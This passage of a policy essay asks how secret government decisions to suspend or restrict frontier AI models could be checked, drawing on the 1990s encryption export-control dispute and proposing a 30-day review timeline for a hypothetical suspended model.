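Secrecy can also hide favouritism. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) estimated in August that about 100 organisations were on the approved list for restricted models, with no published criteria for joining. A small firm left off such a list can't tell whether officials thought it was unsafe or had never heard of it.

Secrecy can also hide weak evidence, as Anthropic alleged about the Fable 5 directive. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders took the company's side in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. Readers can't use either statement to check how dangerous the jailbreak was.

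Partial disclosure can also cause confusion, as the encryption news showed. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, but also said, jointly with two other government offices, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to interpret these announcements (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The NSA's call was for the owners of classified and military networks (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but it was easy to read as a warning to everybody. Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption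 warnings spark confusion*).

The two companies could have avoided some of the confusion by explaining on Wednesday, instead of Saturday, that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to Anthropic's Monday announcement. Saying so earlier would not have helped an attacker. Two companies also found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could and limits how long the secrecy will help.

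### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

Thirty years earlier, the US government tried to restrict encryption itself, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. A State Department official said in a court statement that encryption would help foreign targets hide information vital to national security, including the messages of terrorists and drug smugglers. The government gave this general reason publicly but kept most of the evidence secret, and people in the debate often appealed to classified information that they couldn't show their opponents.

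In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could get both halves and listen in. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret, so buyers couldn't check its strength for themselves. The government asked for comments and received about 320, nearly all hostile, but in February 1994 it adopted the design as a voluntary federal standard. In a Time/CNN poll that spring, 80% of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it was.

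To reassure the public, officials had let five outside cryptographers examine the secret cipher, who reported in 1993 that they had found no significant weakness. They seem to have been right, since nobody published a practical way to break the full cipher after the government declassified it in 1998. But their report covered only the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a sample device and showed that users could encrypt their messages while stopping the police from recovering the key. Few people bought the chip, and the government gradually abandoned the plan.

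Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over his encryption program showed how the licensing worked in practice. The State Department first told him he needed a licence even for his academic paper, and withdrew that claim only after he sued. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), describes the rules the Commerce Department applied after taking over in December 1996. The rules exempted printed code but not the same code on a floppy disk. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

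Two of the three judges found that this gave officials "boundless discretion" over scientific expression. The government had promised that its officials would not abuse their power, but the court held that such promises were irrelevant. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion in September 1999, so it is not a precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the trial judge had barred the government from enforcing the rules in August 1997 but suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed. Bernstein had therefore been waiting about two years when the opinion was withdrawn.

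*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) reports that the 13 members of its 16-expert committee who had security clearances concluded that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information. They wrote that this information was often important to operational questions in specific cases, but was not essential for understanding the policy or deciding how it should change.

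The committee's membership makes this more convincing, because it included a former deputy director of the NSA and a former attorney general, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. The committee also took the officials' worries seriously. It wanted the government to relax export controls progressively but keep some of them, partly to give the security agencies time to adjust. It also complained that the National Research Council could find no full public explanation of why the government had rejected some of the alternatives, which made those alternatives hard to debate.

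The controls eased for several reasons. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Policy Debate* (1996) describes an "odd-couple alliance" of Christian conservatives and civil-liberties liberals against the administration, and technology companies were angry about losing foreign sales. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives was sponsoring a bill to loosen the rules. That September the administration announced it would loosen them itself, and from January 2000 companies could export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review. The lawsuit and the committee's report probably helped, but both had powerful business interests on their side.

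The controls also left a security problem behind. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption once made for export, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

Encryption is an imperfect comparison for frontier models. Encryption methods were already in textbooks and foreign products, whereas a hosted model stays on its developer's machines, so restricting access to it is more likely to work. The encryption dispute is good evidence about whether officials need secrecy to make policy, but it lasted for years, so it doesn't show what they should do when they have only a few hours to decide.

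The committee's distinction still applies. People can debate whether the government should be able to suspend a model, on what grounds and for how long, without seeing secret evidence, though they may need that evidence to judge whether a particular model helped a particular gang.

### Four ways to check a secret decision

**Rules agreed beforehand** let the public argue about an emergency power before it is needed. The old encryption rules included at least one such rule. Companies could easily export most software with 40-bit keys, so they could predict whether an export would be approved without knowing how the NSA broke codes. De Mooy wants an equivalent for AI, with a published list of abilities that trigger a review and secret tests for them.

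Published thresholds go out of date, however. In 1996 the National Research Council recommended making encryption with 56-bit keys easy to export. Two years later a campaign group built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The usual threshold for AI, the amount of computing used in training, has a similar weakness, because developers can make a model more capable afterwards with comparatively little computing. Somebody would have to update the list regularly, and a citizens' assembly could help decide which dangers belong on it.

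**Security-cleared reviewers** can see evidence that the public can't. Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates, cleared lawyers who read the secret evidence against a person and argue for them in a closed hearing. In 2004 a tribunal using this system freed a Libyan man from prison after finding that the government had exaggerated the case against him. But once an advocate has read the secret evidence, she generally can't discuss the case with her client without permission, even to ask where he was on a day the evidence places him in Kabul.

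Cleared reviewers also can't help if nobody consults them. The US court that approves intelligence wiretaps has been able to consult a panel of outside lawyers since 2015. It did not appoint any of them when the FBI applied to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. An inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the lack of clearances could equally be a reason to grant them to more of these organisations. His bill would leave the reviews to the NSA, which also uses software flaws for spying and so has its own interest in who gets a model that can hack.

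**Automatic expiry** requires officials to justify a restriction again if they want to keep it. Gottheimer's bill would give the government 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer release it if officials missed the deadline. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders against models already in use end after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence.

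An expiry date helps only if the people deciding on renewal know what they are renewing. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put end dates on several new surveillance powers. A secret court later interpreted one of these powers as letting the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, when the public and apparently many legislators did not know how the NSA was using it. After Edward Snowden leaked the details in 2013, the next expiry date, in June 2015, forced a real debate, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

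Presidents can also get round an expiry date. When the statute behind the Commerce Department's export controls lapsed in August 1994, President Clinton declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force. Later regulations on encryption also relied on emergency powers, and presidents used such declarations to maintain the controls for most of the next 24 years.

**Publication and independent review afterwards** can't restore the weeks people lost, but officials who expect a review may be more careful. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members could read classified files, published a detailed report on the phone records programme. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. But the review came only after the leak, when the programme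 was more than a decade old. In January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

The government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has similar problems. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent head, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Congress may do some reviewing instead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and have promised to investigate AI companies. Their committees could ask for the Fable file, although a party investigating its opponents is not an independent reviewer.

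### Thirty days with a suspended model

Suppose Congress has passed a law that combines all four remedies. It lets the commerce secretary suspend a public model that gives serious help with an attack if no other public model gives the same help. One Monday, a tester shows officials that a model called Heron has helped plan an attack on a water company's control system.

| Day | Who decides | Who checks | What the public learns |
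|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The secretary suspends Heron immediately | Nobody yet | The model, the type of danger, the legal power used and the end date |
| 3 | The testing centre confirms the danger in writing, or the order lapses | Four congressional committees receive the finding | Whether the centre confirmed it |
| 4 | No new decision | A cleared advocate for Heron's users opens the secret file | Her name and the date of the hearing |
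| 7 | A judge upholds, narrows or ends the order | The advocate and the company argue against it in a closed hearing | The ruling, with any reasons that are safe to publish |
| 14 | The secretary lifts the order if the company's fix works | The testing centre tries the fix, and the advocate sees the results | Whether the fix passed |
| 21 | The secretary says whether she wants a renewal | The advocate examines the new evidence | A summary of that evidence, with a week to comment |
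| 30 | The order ends, unless the judge allows one renewal | The advocate can oppose it | The decision and any new end date |
| 90 | Congress considers changing the law | An independent reviewer with access to the whole file | Whether the evidence was sound and what the suspension cost |

The secretary can act within minutes, which answers the argument from urgency, but she can't act alone for long. The written finding, the notice to committees within 48 hours and the 30-day limit come from the Atlantic Council's proposal, and the rest fills gaps in it.

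The early checks matter more than the expiry date. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, so a 30-day limit would not have helped its users. A hearing on day 7 might have helped them, if the judge had agreed with Anthropic that other public models could do the same things.

Users would give most of their input in the first three days. The advocate would collect their evidence before she opened the file, because afterwards she might not be able to speak to them freely. A hospital in Leeds could tell her that it used Heron to check its software and needed two months to switch. She couldn't tell the hospital what Heron had done, but she could ask the judge to exempt the hospital. The law would have to explicitly allow her to represent users abroad, since they may have no constitutional rights to rely on.

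This system would still have weak points. Two days may be too short to repeat a difficult test, so the centre might confirm a danger it was unsure about rather than risk being blamed for an attack. Judges often defer to officials on national security. If they upheld every suspension over a five-year period, that could mean secretaries were careful or judges were timid, and only the day-90 reviews would help people tell which.

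Some secrets would also need to be kept past the publication date. If Heron had found a weakness in encryption that half the internet still used, the reviewer couldn't safely describe it on day 90. De Mooy argues that classification should cover technical findings but never the existence, length or outcome of a review, so the reviewer could still publish those. Each time an agency wanted to delay publication of the technical findings, the law could require a new date and the consent of somebody outside the agency.
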